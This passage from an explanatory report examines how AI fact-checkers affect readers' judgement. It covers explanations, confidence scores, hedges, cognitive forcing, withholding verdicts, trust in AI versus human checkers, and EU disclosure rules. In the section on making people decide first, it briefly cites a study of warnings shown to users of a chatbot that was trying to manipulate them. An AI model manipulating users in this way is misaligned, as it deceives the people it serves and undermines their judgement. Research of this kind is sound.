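People with an explanation were much less likely to open every document. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, alone or with one document, often gave them enough to decide. They may have been right to stop there, because they accepted about as many correct verdicts, and about as many incorrect ones, as the group that read more. Still, many users will skip some of the evidence whenever a summary is available, even if the evidence is a click away.

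Participants who trusted the system more said they relied less on the documents (a correlation of −0.29) and more on the explanations (0.26). Both links are weak, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation between people. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust leads people to check the evidence. Checking may also have lowered trust, because participants filled in the trust questionnaire at the end, after the documents had shown some of them that the system made mistakes. Ding and colleagues also found lower trust in answers whose citations participants had checked. In either case, the people who trust a system most are the least likely to notice when its evidence doesn't support its verdict.

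Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that people's opinions of outlets would not affect the results, and they told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants complained about the missing names and tried to work out where the documents came from. They looked at the format and the language, and most often at whether a document contained statistics. Although nothing on the page identified a source as respectable, one participant said they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources".

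This habit is risky because anyone can put a number in a misleading article. Showing the document lets readers check whether the explanation matches it, but not whether the document is right. If a checker accurately summarises a bad article, even a careful reader will find no mismatch. Naming the source would help readers who know its reputation, though the votes on news citations suggest that many users would take little notice.

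### Why the explanations did no measurable harm

Warren and colleagues credit the difference from earlier experiments mainly to the evidence. Participants could open a document without leaving the page, and the explanations pointed to particular passages in it, which made a mismatch between explanation and document easier to spot. Several participants said they had caught errors by comparing the two. The researchers add that fact-checking may have felt more serious than answering quiz questions. They also note that in another experiment people clicked on links only about 7% of the time, even when the subject was health.

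Comparison with other experiments partly supports the first of these reasons. Explanations did the most damage when they replaced the evidence, as they did for Irons and colleagues' explanation group. However, when ChatGPT was wrong, Si and colleagues' participants did worse with both its explanation and the evidence paragraphs than with the paragraphs alone, so showing the evidence does not always prevent the damage.

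That difference may come from what the comparison groups saw. Si and colleagues' comparison group read paragraphs without a verdict, whereas all of Warren and colleagues' participants saw a verdict, including those who got no explanation. Danry and colleagues found that a wrong verdict alone causes most of the harm that a wrong explanation causes, so adding an explanation to a verdict could do less further harm.

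The task also encouraged caution. In an early version, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. The first three testers mostly read the documents and ignored the AI. To draw attention back to the system, the researchers instead asked participants to choose between using its verdict and doing more research, and allowed five minutes per claim. Participants were now explicitly judging whether to believe the system, and they could reject a doubtful verdict without penalty and without deciding what was true. Kim and colleagues' participants had to pick an answer, and they accepted between 68% and 83% of the wrong ones. The questions in that study were also harder to answer from general knowledge, so the choice of responses explains only part of the difference between the two results. Neither experiment measured how often people half-believe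 an answer and move on, as someone reading a chatbot's reply on a phone can do.

Finally, the experiment could have missed a real effect. People with a verdict explanation accepted 39.5% of the wrong verdicts, four percentage points more than people without one. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the true difference between a 4-point decrease and a 12-point increase. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations increased agreement with wrong answers by about 5 points without links and 9 points with them, and both figures fall inside that range. Warren and colleagues have good evidence that explanations did not cause a large increase in overreliance when the documents were at hand, but a small increase remains possible.

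The explanations in this experiment quoted or paraphrased the documents, and two documents could largely settle most of the claims. Warren and colleagues warn that explanations that cherry-pick evidence could be highly persuasive, and that people may find the cherry-picking harder to detect when the documents are longer or more complex.

### Google Gemini's double-check

The "double-check" feature of Google's chatbot Gemini is one of the best-known attempts to build such checking into a public product. Google has described it as "built-in fact checking". After receiving an answer, a user could press a button to make the software search the web for each statement and then colour the text. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a library of design examples, lists the steps shown on screen, from searching to evaluating Gemini's statements to preparing the results.

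The colours were a weaker guide to accuracy than they seemed. According to an older Google help page, green meant that the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant. Text without a colour either made no factual claim or could not be evaluated. Similar content is not necessarily evidence for a statement, so a false claim that many websites repeat, such as the windmill meme, might well turn green. Orange covered both statements that the web contradicts and statements that nobody has written about, which call for different responses from the reader.

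Clicking on a coloured statement brought up a link found by a search engine, but Gemini had not necessarily used that page to write its answer. The links therefore did not reliably show what the answer was based on. Still, for someone who only wants to know whether a statement is true, an independent source may be better than the source of the chatbot's error.

It is unclear whether Google still offers the feature. Google's current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, does not mention it. The page describes links within the answer and a Sources button that opens a panel of links beside it. It also says that some answers have no sources. "Double-check" still appears in a heading in Google's index of help pages, but the article under it is the one about related sources. *Gemini's Double-Check Response* (2026), a video tutorial from 19 May, still shows the option in a menu under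 the answer. Google may have withdrawn the feature since then, or may just have stopped documenting it.

The Sources button leaves users to compare the answer with the evidence themselves, and it takes an extra click. Android Authority (2025) reported that the button was replacing a row of sources that users could scroll through directly under the answer. Google's search engine, by contrast, made the links in its AI answers more prominent in October 2026 so that users could check the facts, Diaz (2026) reports in *Only the facts*. More people may now open the links, but if Li and Aral's results apply here, the links will also raise trust among people who don't open them, whether or not the pages support the answer.

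## Showing uncertainty and slowing the user down

Many people never open the evidence, so a fact-checker might help them more by marking which verdicts to doubt. It could also withhold its verdict until they have thought about the claim themselves. Most experiments on these ideas used medical questions, exam questions or pictures of meals. Only a few used claims that someone might want checked, and results from the other tasks may not apply to fact-checking.

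### Where a certainty score comes from

A language model that has to choose between "true" and "false" computes a number for each option, called a logit. Software converts the logits, here l₁ for "true" and l₂ for "false", into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(true) = exp(l₁) / [exp(l₁) + exp(l₂)]

The entropy of the two probabilities is

H = −P(true) · log₂ P(true) − P(false) · log₂ P(false)

The entropy H is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one verdict and 1 when it splits the probability evenly between two verdicts. For a split of 95% to 5%, H is 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29. For 60% to 40%, H is 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97, almost the maximum.

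One simple way to turn entropy into a certainty score is to subtract it from 1, which gives 71% for the first split and 3% for the second. On that scale, the 31% next to the windmill verdict would mean that the model gave "false" a probability of about 82%, and the 73% next to the wrong verdict on tea bags would mean that it gave "true" about 95%. Showing the probabilities themselves would probably confuse fewer people.

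The tea bag example also shows the limits of any such certainty score. The score measures how strongly the model favours a verdict given the documents it has read, and the model can favour one strongly because it misread the documents or because they are wrong. Adding a third label for inconclusive evidence creates another problem. A model that is 95% sure the evidence is inconclusive has low entropy, and so a high certainty score, even though it hasn't determined whether the claim is true.

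Many commercial chatbots also don't give developers access to the logits, the model's internal numbers. A developer can ask such a chatbot to state its confidence, but *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that these statements are overconfident and unreliable. A developer can also ask the same question in several wordings and count how often the answer changes, but this takes more computing, and the count reflects both uncertainty about the claim and sensitivity to the wording.

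### Calibration

A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the verdicts marked 80%, for example, 80% should be correct. The usual measure sorts N verdicts into bins by score and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts in it, n:

calibration error = sum over bins of (n / N) · |average score − share correct|

Suppose a checker gives 50 verdicts a confidence of 90%, and 40 of them (80%) are right. It gives another 50 a confidence of 60%, and 30 of them (60%) are right. The first group is off by 10 percentage points and the second by none, so the calibration error, which is the average over all 100 verdicts, is 5 points.

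Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A checker that is right 70% of the time and puts 70% on every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its scores which verdicts to doubt. For that, right verdicts have to score higher than wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Researchers measure it by how often a randomly chosen right verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% of the time if scores were assigned by chance.

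A language model's internal probabilities distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones better than readers of its explanations do. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 Americans read a model's answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The three models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates did so only 59% to 60% of the time when they read the models' ordinary explanations, which did not convey the information about reliability contained in the probabilities.

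### Percentages and labels

The obvious remedy is to display the system's certainty score. In the windmill experiment, which did involve fact-checking, people accepted verdicts more often when this score was high, even though it was unrelated to whether the verdict was right. Warren and colleagues had balanced certainty scores across correct and incorrect verdicts, so people gained nothing by relying on the score.

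A much larger experiment found a weaker response. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong (one advised watering a snake plant every day). Some participants saw a confidence label of "high" or "low", some saw a score of 85% or 30%, and others saw source icons, with or without a sentence about how far the sources agreed. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on a five-point scale, and low-confidence ones 3.62. The effect may have been small because each person saw only one answer. A score of 30% probably means more to someone who has just seen several of 85%.

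Users initially trusted percentages the least of all the displays, even though most of the eight people the researchers had interviewed beforehand preferred them to labels because they seemed exact. The interviewees also disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings within an hour. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked, so she didn't need to. This last interpretation is the dangerous one, because it leads users to stop checking when the display is meant to warn them.

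Showing uncertainty for smaller parts of an answer can make users agree with an AI more without helping them detect its errors. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, found this effect when the uncertainty of individual words was marked.

### Hedges

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an invented search engine that was wrong half the time, and all could search the web. For two groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers added the hedges at random to both right and wrong answers.

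| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference compared with no hedges. They raised accuracy by about nine points without slowing people down overall, but made them less keen to use the system. People with no AI still did best, which reflects the system being wrong half the time more than it reflects the effect of hedging.

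Kim and colleagues also looked at right and wrong answers separately, though they had not planned this analysis. Without hedges, people accepted 67% of the wrong answers. Within the first-person group, they accepted 56% of wrong answers that had no hedge and 48% of those that had one, while acceptance of right answers fell from 92% to 89%. General hedges had larger effects, lowering acceptance from 67% to 52% for wrong answers and from 95% to 83% for right ones.

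Applying the earlier break-even formula for explanations to these figures gives a rough guide to when hedging helps. A first-person hedge improves readers' accuracy if the answers that carry it are right less than about 74% of the time, and a general hedge does so below about 57%. A checker that hedges every verdict would therefore leave readers worse off if its verdicts are right more often than the limit for the hedge it uses. A checker with a well-calibrated confidence score could hedge only the verdicts that fall below that limit.

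Readers also have to recognize that a hedge signals uncertainty. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 did, taking them to mean that the system had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought the hedges were there to avoid liability or to make the system seem more human, which would give them little reason to check the answer.

### Longer answers sound surer

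In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length. Both strongly affected how likely people thought an answer was to be right. People were most confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident in those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when the model gave only the answer and how sure it was. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

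So if a fact-checker displays "I'm not sure" followed by three fluent paragraphs, users may take the warning less seriously. Keeping doubtful verdicts short would be a simple precaution, although participants in these experiments weren't checking news claims.

The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal probability. They did this by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched, such as ratings of "I am not sure" answers when the model's probability was low. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most had no specialist knowledge, and knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those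 questions. A person who doubts a fact-check is better placed if there is evidence to read.

### Explaining where the doubt comes from

Users can't tell from a number or a hedge which evidence to read. CLUE, Sun and colleagues' fact-checking method, tries to show them by having the model point to the passages whose agreement or conflict explains its uncertainty. It takes a claim and two or three pieces of evidence, and first measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy over three possible verdicts ("supports", "refutes" and "neutral").

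Next, CLUE looks for the passages that mattered to the verdict. Language models process text using attention, a set of weights that determine how much each word draws on every other word. CLUE finds the component in the model's final layer whose attention is most important to the verdict, then reads the weights that connect words in the claim with words in each document, and words in one document with words in another. A clustering algorithm groups strongly connected words into pairs of phrases and gives each pair an importance score. A language model then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

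Finally, the three most important pairs go into a prompt. The model gives its verdict and explains how these agreements and conflicts affect its certainty. A stronger variant also cuts some of the model's attention to all other words to a hundredth of the normal weight as it writes.

The software CLUE produced the misleading phrase pairing in the windmill experiment. Sun and colleagues list fragmentary phrases and wrong labels among its known faults.

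The explanations were tested for faithfulness with Siegel and colleagues' word-insertion method, using the change in entropy to measure each word's effect. For models that were simply asked to explain their uncertainty, the correlation was slightly negative, between −0.03 and −0.13. The stronger variant of CLUE did better, at 0.02 to 0.10, but even 0.10 is close to no correlation.

The evidence that readers prefer CLUE is also weaker than it looks. For each of 40 claims, twelve people ranked three explanations, two of which came from CLUE, so a CLUE explanation would have come first about 67% of the time by chance. A CLUE explanation came first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% of the time for overall quality.

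Showing these explanations in the windmill experiment did not change how often people accepted right or wrong verdicts. The explanations may even discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* found that people who saw uncertainty attached to relations within an answer followed fewer links, ran fewer web searches, and reported relying more on the AI. CLUE also explains only the uncertainty that comes from conflicting evidence, while the problem with breaking news is more often that there is hardly any evidence yet.

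### Making people decide first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Researchers call these methods cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice in an experiment that much of the later work builds on. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested which ingredient to replace.

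Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation and in some cases a confidence percentage. Others had to decide first and could then revise their choice, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three designs that withheld the suggestion at first. None of those three did significantly better than the others. Adding a confidence percentage to the immediate suggestion made no significant difference.

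Across all the meals, people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, so losses on the AI's correct suggestions must have offset most of the gain on its errors. Even with forcing, people were right only 27% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences were within the margin of error. Across all the designs, the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system least. A reader scrolling through a feed would be unlikely to wait 30 seconds for each post, as one design requires. The researchers did not measure how much time the other two designs added.

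The forcing designs worked best for people who enjoy effortful thinking, whose acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. For everyone else it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Only the first group clearly disliked the designs, so a company that surveyed those users might well remove the designs even though they helped this group most.

It is unclear how far this applies to fact-checking. Danry and colleagues, Schmitt and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all asked people to judge a claim or article before they saw the AI's verdict. Wrong verdicts still misled people in the first two experiments, and the third included no wrong verdicts. Judging first may have made people less likely to be misled, but these experiments can't show whether it did, because none compared them with others who saw the verdict straight away. DeVerna and colleagues tested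 advice on demand directly, and the button in their experiment did not improve discernment.

Requiring more effort from users doesn't always make a warning more effective. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings shown to people using a chatbot that was trying to manipulate them. Some participants could dismiss a warning at once, while others had to type a response before continuing. Only the dismissible warnings significantly changed how often people went along with the chatbot. The typed responses could be of any length and content, so people may have learned to type something and move on.

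### Leaving the verdict out

A fact-checker can also use a lower level of automation, meaning that it takes over a smaller share of the task, from gathering information to making the decision. It would find and arrange the evidence and leave the verdict to the user. One version, which researchers call evaluative AI, gives the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one.

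The contrastive explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment come close to this. People accepted fewer wrong verdicts with them, but also misjudged more of the claims that ChatGPT had got right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tests a related format, in which AI argues both sides before a human judge, and finds that it works better than advice from a single AI.

In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues tested the idea on misinformation. In Germany in 2024, 99 mostly young participants judged ten social media posts with the help of a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. For five posts, the chatbot began by telling them whether the post contained misinformation, with a qualifier such as "probably". For the other five, it began by saying only that there were many different opinions and pieces of information about the post, and offered to help.

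People judged 82% of posts correctly with the verdict and 76% without it. They sent slightly more messages without it (1.29 per post instead of 1.14), which is the study's closest measure of extra time spent. They trusted both versions about equally. The researchers do not report how often people accepted wrong verdicts, so we can't tell whether leaving out the verdict protects against them. The version without the verdict was also a weak form of evaluative support, because people saw evidence only if they asked for it, and some participants never sent a message.

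The benefit was larger when the evidence was on screen. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people checked an AI's answers against an article. Those shown three retrieved paragraphs caught about twice as many of the AI's errors as those shown an explanation, though they took longer and trusted the AI's answers less. These results favour showing people evidence over merely withholding the conclusion, since someone who gets neither a verdict nor evidence has to do the whole check alone.

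### When to give no verdict

For some claims the best output is no verdict at all. Whether that is so depends on how likely the verdict is to be right, how readily people would believe it if it were wrong, and how bad that would be. Let p be the chance that the verdict is right, and let a and b be the rates at which people accept right and wrong verdicts, as before. Let K be the harm of believing a wrong verdict divided by the benefit of believing a right one. Giving the verdict does more good than harm if p·a is greater than (1 − p)·b·K, which means

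p > bK / (a + bK)

With the acceptance rates for explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment (98% and 60%) and K = 1, the limit is 38%. A system that chooses between two verdicts gives its choice a probability of at least 50%, so if its scores are calibrated, it should never decline to answer at this limit. If a wrong verdict does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, as it might for a drug dose, the limit rises to 86% with explanations, but to 69% with the retrieved paragraphs (acceptance rates of 84% and 19%). A system can therefore answer more questions safely if its display helps people catch errors.

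These limits are only illustrative because the rates come from one experiment on a different task. The calculation also assumes that p is accurate. An overconfident system would give verdicts on claims where it should withhold them.

The reason a system declines to give a verdict also matters, because it affects what the reader should do next. AVeriTeC has separate labels for too little evidence and conflicting evidence. A reader has reason to wait if there is too little evidence on a breaking story, but can examine conflicting evidence now. An entropy score can be the same in both cases, so the system would have to explain the difference in words.

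In a survey of 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence in its answer to a health question. Interviewees tended to see an admission of low confidence as honest, and one said a confident answer that proved wrong would probably make him stop using AI. The researchers conclude that chatbots should err on the side of caution.

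Their experiment supports this only in part. When participants learned that the chatbot's answer was wrong, their trust fell by 1.42 points out of 5, about three times as much as it rose when they learned that the answer was right. That is a reason to avoid giving wrong verdicts. But the confidence display made little difference, as trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence displays and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Outside an experiment, most people never learn that a particular verdict was wrong, so a careless system may not lose their trust.

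Caution also has drawbacks. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. A bare refusal to give a verdict may also mislead users, since ChatGPT's "unsure" answers made false headlines more believable. A system that declines to give a verdict could instead present the available evidence, as some fact-checkers do, and list what it searched for but did not find.

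## Whether users trust AI, human or crowd fact-checkers

The same verdict, explanation and evidence can affect readers differently depending on which checker is named. Most readers can't repeat a check, so they judge the checker. This is sensible if some checkers are right more often than others and readers know which. But few people know how often a particular AI system is right, so they rely on general beliefs about machines.

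### Two opposite beliefs about machines

Psychologists call such a belief a machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that people apply to whatever they think a computer has done. The same person can believe both that machines are more objective and precise than people (the positive form) and that machines lack human judgement (the negative form).

In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how these beliefs affect trust in fact-checkers. They showed 291 American adults six headlines in simulated social media posts. Some saw labels from an AI system, and others saw labels from human fact-checkers. Some "false" labels referred to information that contradicted the post, some pointed out suspicious or unusual wording, and some gave no reason.

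On average, participants trusted the AI and human checkers about equally. Trust was higher when the display made people think of machines as objective, and lower when it made them think of machines as lacking judgement. Mengqi Liao says in Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* that these two views cancelled each other out.

Participants tended to trust AI more to scan posts for telltale wording, and humans more to piece together evidence or interpret a complicated situation. Doubts about AI's abilities were more likely to come up when the explanation cited evidence, although participants understood that kind of explanation better than the one about wording. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because citing evidence gives readers something to check but also reminds them more of what they think AI can't do. Lower trust may not be entirely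 bad, since people who trusted the system less in Warren and colleagues' windmill experiment said they relied more on the documents.

These beliefs describe older software more accurately than current systems. A calmly written falsehood can fool programs that look for suspicious phrasing, while newer agents mostly search for and compare sources. S. Shyam Sundar, another of the researchers, thinks AI can be much better than humans at sifting evidence from many sources, "despite what people think".

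The finding of equal trust is imprecise. With about 145 people per type of checker, even an observed difference of zero would be consistent with a true difference of nearly a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary) in either direction. The experiment measured trust, so it can't show whether people would accept more wrong verdicts from one type of checker than from another.

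### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

If an AI label triggers both beliefs, its overall effect on trust is the difference between two quantities:

change in trust = w₁ · (gain in perceived objectivity) − w₂ · (gain in perceived lack of judgement)

The weights w₁ and w₂ show how much each belief matters to the reader. This formula simplifies the argument and does not come from the paper. Suppose that both weights are 0.5 and that an AI label raises both beliefs by 0.6 points. Trust then doesn't change. If the topic seems to need more judgement and the second belief rises by 1 point instead, trust falls by 0.2. Studies that each use one topic and one kind of explanation could therefore find that people prefer AI, prefer humans or have no preference, and each finding could be correct for the materials tested.

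In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) asked Facebook users about moderation decisions made by paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of ordinary users. Participants considered algorithms the most impartial, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, but thought expert panels more legitimate, so a study that asked only about impartiality would have ranked algorithms first.

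Later results conflict more clearly. *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 480 people rated AI fact-checks lower in quality and joint human-AI ones higher. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain in which an AI checker did better than a human one, mainly among progressives. But LSE USAPP (2025), a blog on American politics, suggests that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with political misinformation, based on an experiment with 1,450 Republicans. Reactions can also depend on which AI is used, since partisans respond differently to Grok when they see its name. In Tang and colleagues' experiment with 537 people, the source of the advice made only a small difference.

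Trust also depends on how the checker argues. Chen, Dai and Mou (2026), in *AI Claims Authority*, compared corrections that cited evidence with corrections that appealed to authority. AI lost credibility when it appealed to authority, though less so among people who believed more strongly in machines' abilities. If a study gives AI and human checkers different styles of argument, a difference in trust could therefore come from the style rather than from whether the checker is labelled AI or human.

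Some readers may prefer a machine because they distrust people. Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agency in Fact-Checking*, studied how 506 people reacted to news about conspiracy theories. Among those inclined to believe in conspiracies, AI fact-checkers could strengthen the intention to act against false news by triggering positive beliefs about machines. The researchers suggest that such people are mostly sceptical of other humans. This distrust can't be the main reason chatbots succeed in debunking conspiracy theories, though, because they also succeed when people mistake them for humans.

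### Whether an AI byline weakens a fact-check

Readers could have doubts about an AI checker and still believe its verdict. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three online experiments with 3,978 people. The fact-checks were presented as written by humans, written entirely by AI, or written by humans and automatically found by AI.

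The fact-checks still improved discernment when participants knew about the AI, even among people who had not viewed AI positively beforehand. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew AI had played a role. Neither kind of fact-check significantly changed how participants felt about the politicians concerned or how competent they considered them.

These experiments were larger than the one by Liao and colleagues, and they measured belief, which matters more here than trust. They suggest that a publisher can disclose AI's role without making accurate fact-checks useless. But if an AI byline does little to stop people from believing a right verdict, it probably does little to stop them from believing a wrong one. An experiment would need to include wrong verdicts to confirm this.

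### When a crowd seems as legitimate as experts

Platforms also have to choose who should decide when users disagree with the outcome. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023 to rate imaginary juries that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. The researchers told participants to suppose they disagreed with a jury's decision, because people rarely question the authority of someone who agrees with them.

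Each participant rated 20 juries on five questions, which covered matters such as fairness, trustworthiness and whether the jury should have the authority to decide. Expert juries always had three members. Lay juries had 3, 30 or 3,000, and in some versions their members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. Some juries discussed the content, while in others the members worked alone. The table shows average ratings for the simplest version of each type of jury, in which lay juries had three untested members and all jurors worked alone.

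| Who decides | Legitimacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.45 |
| Lay jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Participants rated lay juries as more legitimate when they had 30 members rather than 3, when members had to pass a test, and when members could talk to each other. Increasing the size to 3,000 did not raise the rating further. A nationally representative jury of 30 tested members who discussed the content scored 4.21 for legitimacy, and a politically balanced one scored 4.15, both similar to subject experts working alone. Discussion raised the experts' rating to about 4.33, but when participants had to choose between two juries, they picked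 the best lay juries about as often as they picked experts who could discuss the content.

Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still above a basic lay jury. Republicans preferred lay juries with all the improvements to experts who could confer with each other, while Democrats still preferred the experts. The test raised Republicans' ratings of lay juries overall, so they did value knowledge. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans object more to who the experts are than to expertise itself. This gives some support to Meta's choice of a crowd, but only if the crowd has certain features. A system that requires agreement between people who usually disagree has something like political balance, but participants did not rate that rule. They gave a plain jury of platform users the lowest score of any human jury.

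The studies asked different questions, which may explain why the algorithm scored barely better than a coin flip in Martel and colleagues' study while Liao and colleagues found equal trust. Martel and colleagues asked who should have the power to decide, and gave participants no details about the algorithm. Liao and colleagues showed actual verdicts, most with reasons. A person may be happy to consult a chatbot and still object to a platform letting software settle a dispute. Attitudes may also have changed since 2023, as far more people now use AI.

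Legitimacy, like trust, can lead people to accept wrong verdicts as well as right ones, and a jury's popularity doesn't show whether it is accurate. Participants liked juries that held discussions, but Martel and colleagues note that research is mixed on whether discussion improves a group's judgement.

### Whether disclosure helps readers judge a verdict

An "AI" label helps readers judge verdicts only if they can use it to decide which ones to doubt. They can do this on a page that mixes human and AI checks, provided that one kind is right more often and they know which. If every verdict comes from the same AI system, right and wrong verdicts carry the same label, which may only make people more or less willing to accept all of them.

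Suppose the label lowers the acceptance of right and wrong verdicts by the same amount, d. By the accuracy formula from the first section, where p is the share of right verdicts, readers' accuracy then changes by

−p·d + (1 − p)·d = (1 − 2p)·d

If 90% of verdicts are right and users' acceptance of right and wrong verdicts falls equally by 10 percentage points, their accuracy falls by 8 points. General suspicion improves accuracy only when the system is wrong more often than right.

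The effect may be worse than a uniform shift. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested AI labels on science texts for social media with 433 people. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, the label made true posts less credible and false ones more credible, the opposite of what a warning should do. One possible reason, according to The Debrief, is that the label triggered the positive belief about machines, which made false claims seem more objective. That doesn't explain why true posts lost credibility. The negative belief may have been stronger for those, but the reason could equally be how the two sets of texts were written.

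These labels were on ordinary posts, and readers may treat a fact-check differently because they expect it to be objective. PsyPost describes another study of ordinary content, in which labelling political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Chae and Tewksbury's results for fact-checks look more like this second finding. None of these experiments gives good evidence that readers can use an AI label to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

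A more informative label would describe the system's record on the kind of claim being checked. For example, "This system is usually right about old rumours but often wrong about breaking news" would give readers a reason to trust its verdicts on old rumours more, as long as the operator had measured its accuracy on both. Liao similarly suggests that fact-checking programs should teach people what AI is good and bad at, so that they don't rely on outdated ideas about machines.

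### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required certain disclosures since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), telling people that they are dealing with AI is meant to help them make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

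Three of the duties matter here. Companies that provide an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that users know it is AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that provide systems for generating text must add marks that software can detect, though systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Organisations that use AI to generate text on matters of public interest must tell readers so when they publish it. This last duty does not apply if someone takes editorial responsibility for the text and either a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has controlled it.

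How the rules apply to a fact-check depends on how people receive it. The table is an interpretation of the guidelines, not a list of the Commission's own examples.

| Form of fact-check | Must readers learn that AI produced it? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer to one user | Yes, because the user is interacting with AI |
| Chatbot's reply in a public thread | Yes for the person who asked, and probably for other readers if the subject is of public interest |
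| AI-written explanation published without human review | Yes, if the subject is of public interest |
| AI-drafted article that an editor has properly checked | No |
| The single word "False" under a post | Unclear |

Single words don't need the machine-readable marks. Short texts are also exempt from the duty to inform readers if they don't materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. But "False" under a news post communicates an opinion about a fact, so a platform could not safely assume that its AI labels are exempt from that duty.

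The European Commission does not count spell-checking, automated review or cursory approval towards the exception for reviewed text. It expects reviewers with relevant knowledge to check at least the accuracy of the content. Crowd ratings would therefore probably not be enough, especially if nobody holds editorial responsibility. The Act does not require people to disclose AI they use for personal, non-professional purposes. Platforms that only carry AI text written by others also have no duty to disclose it, but a platform that runs its own checker does. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

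Disclosure can also help people work out whom to hold responsible for a mistake, even if it doesn't help them spot one. The notices on the mislabelled Kyiv posts, for instance, named only fact-checkers, not Meta's software. Article 50 might not prevent this from happening again in the EU, because software that copies a human's rating from one post to another isn't necessarily generating text.

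## Asking chatbots to check posts in public threads

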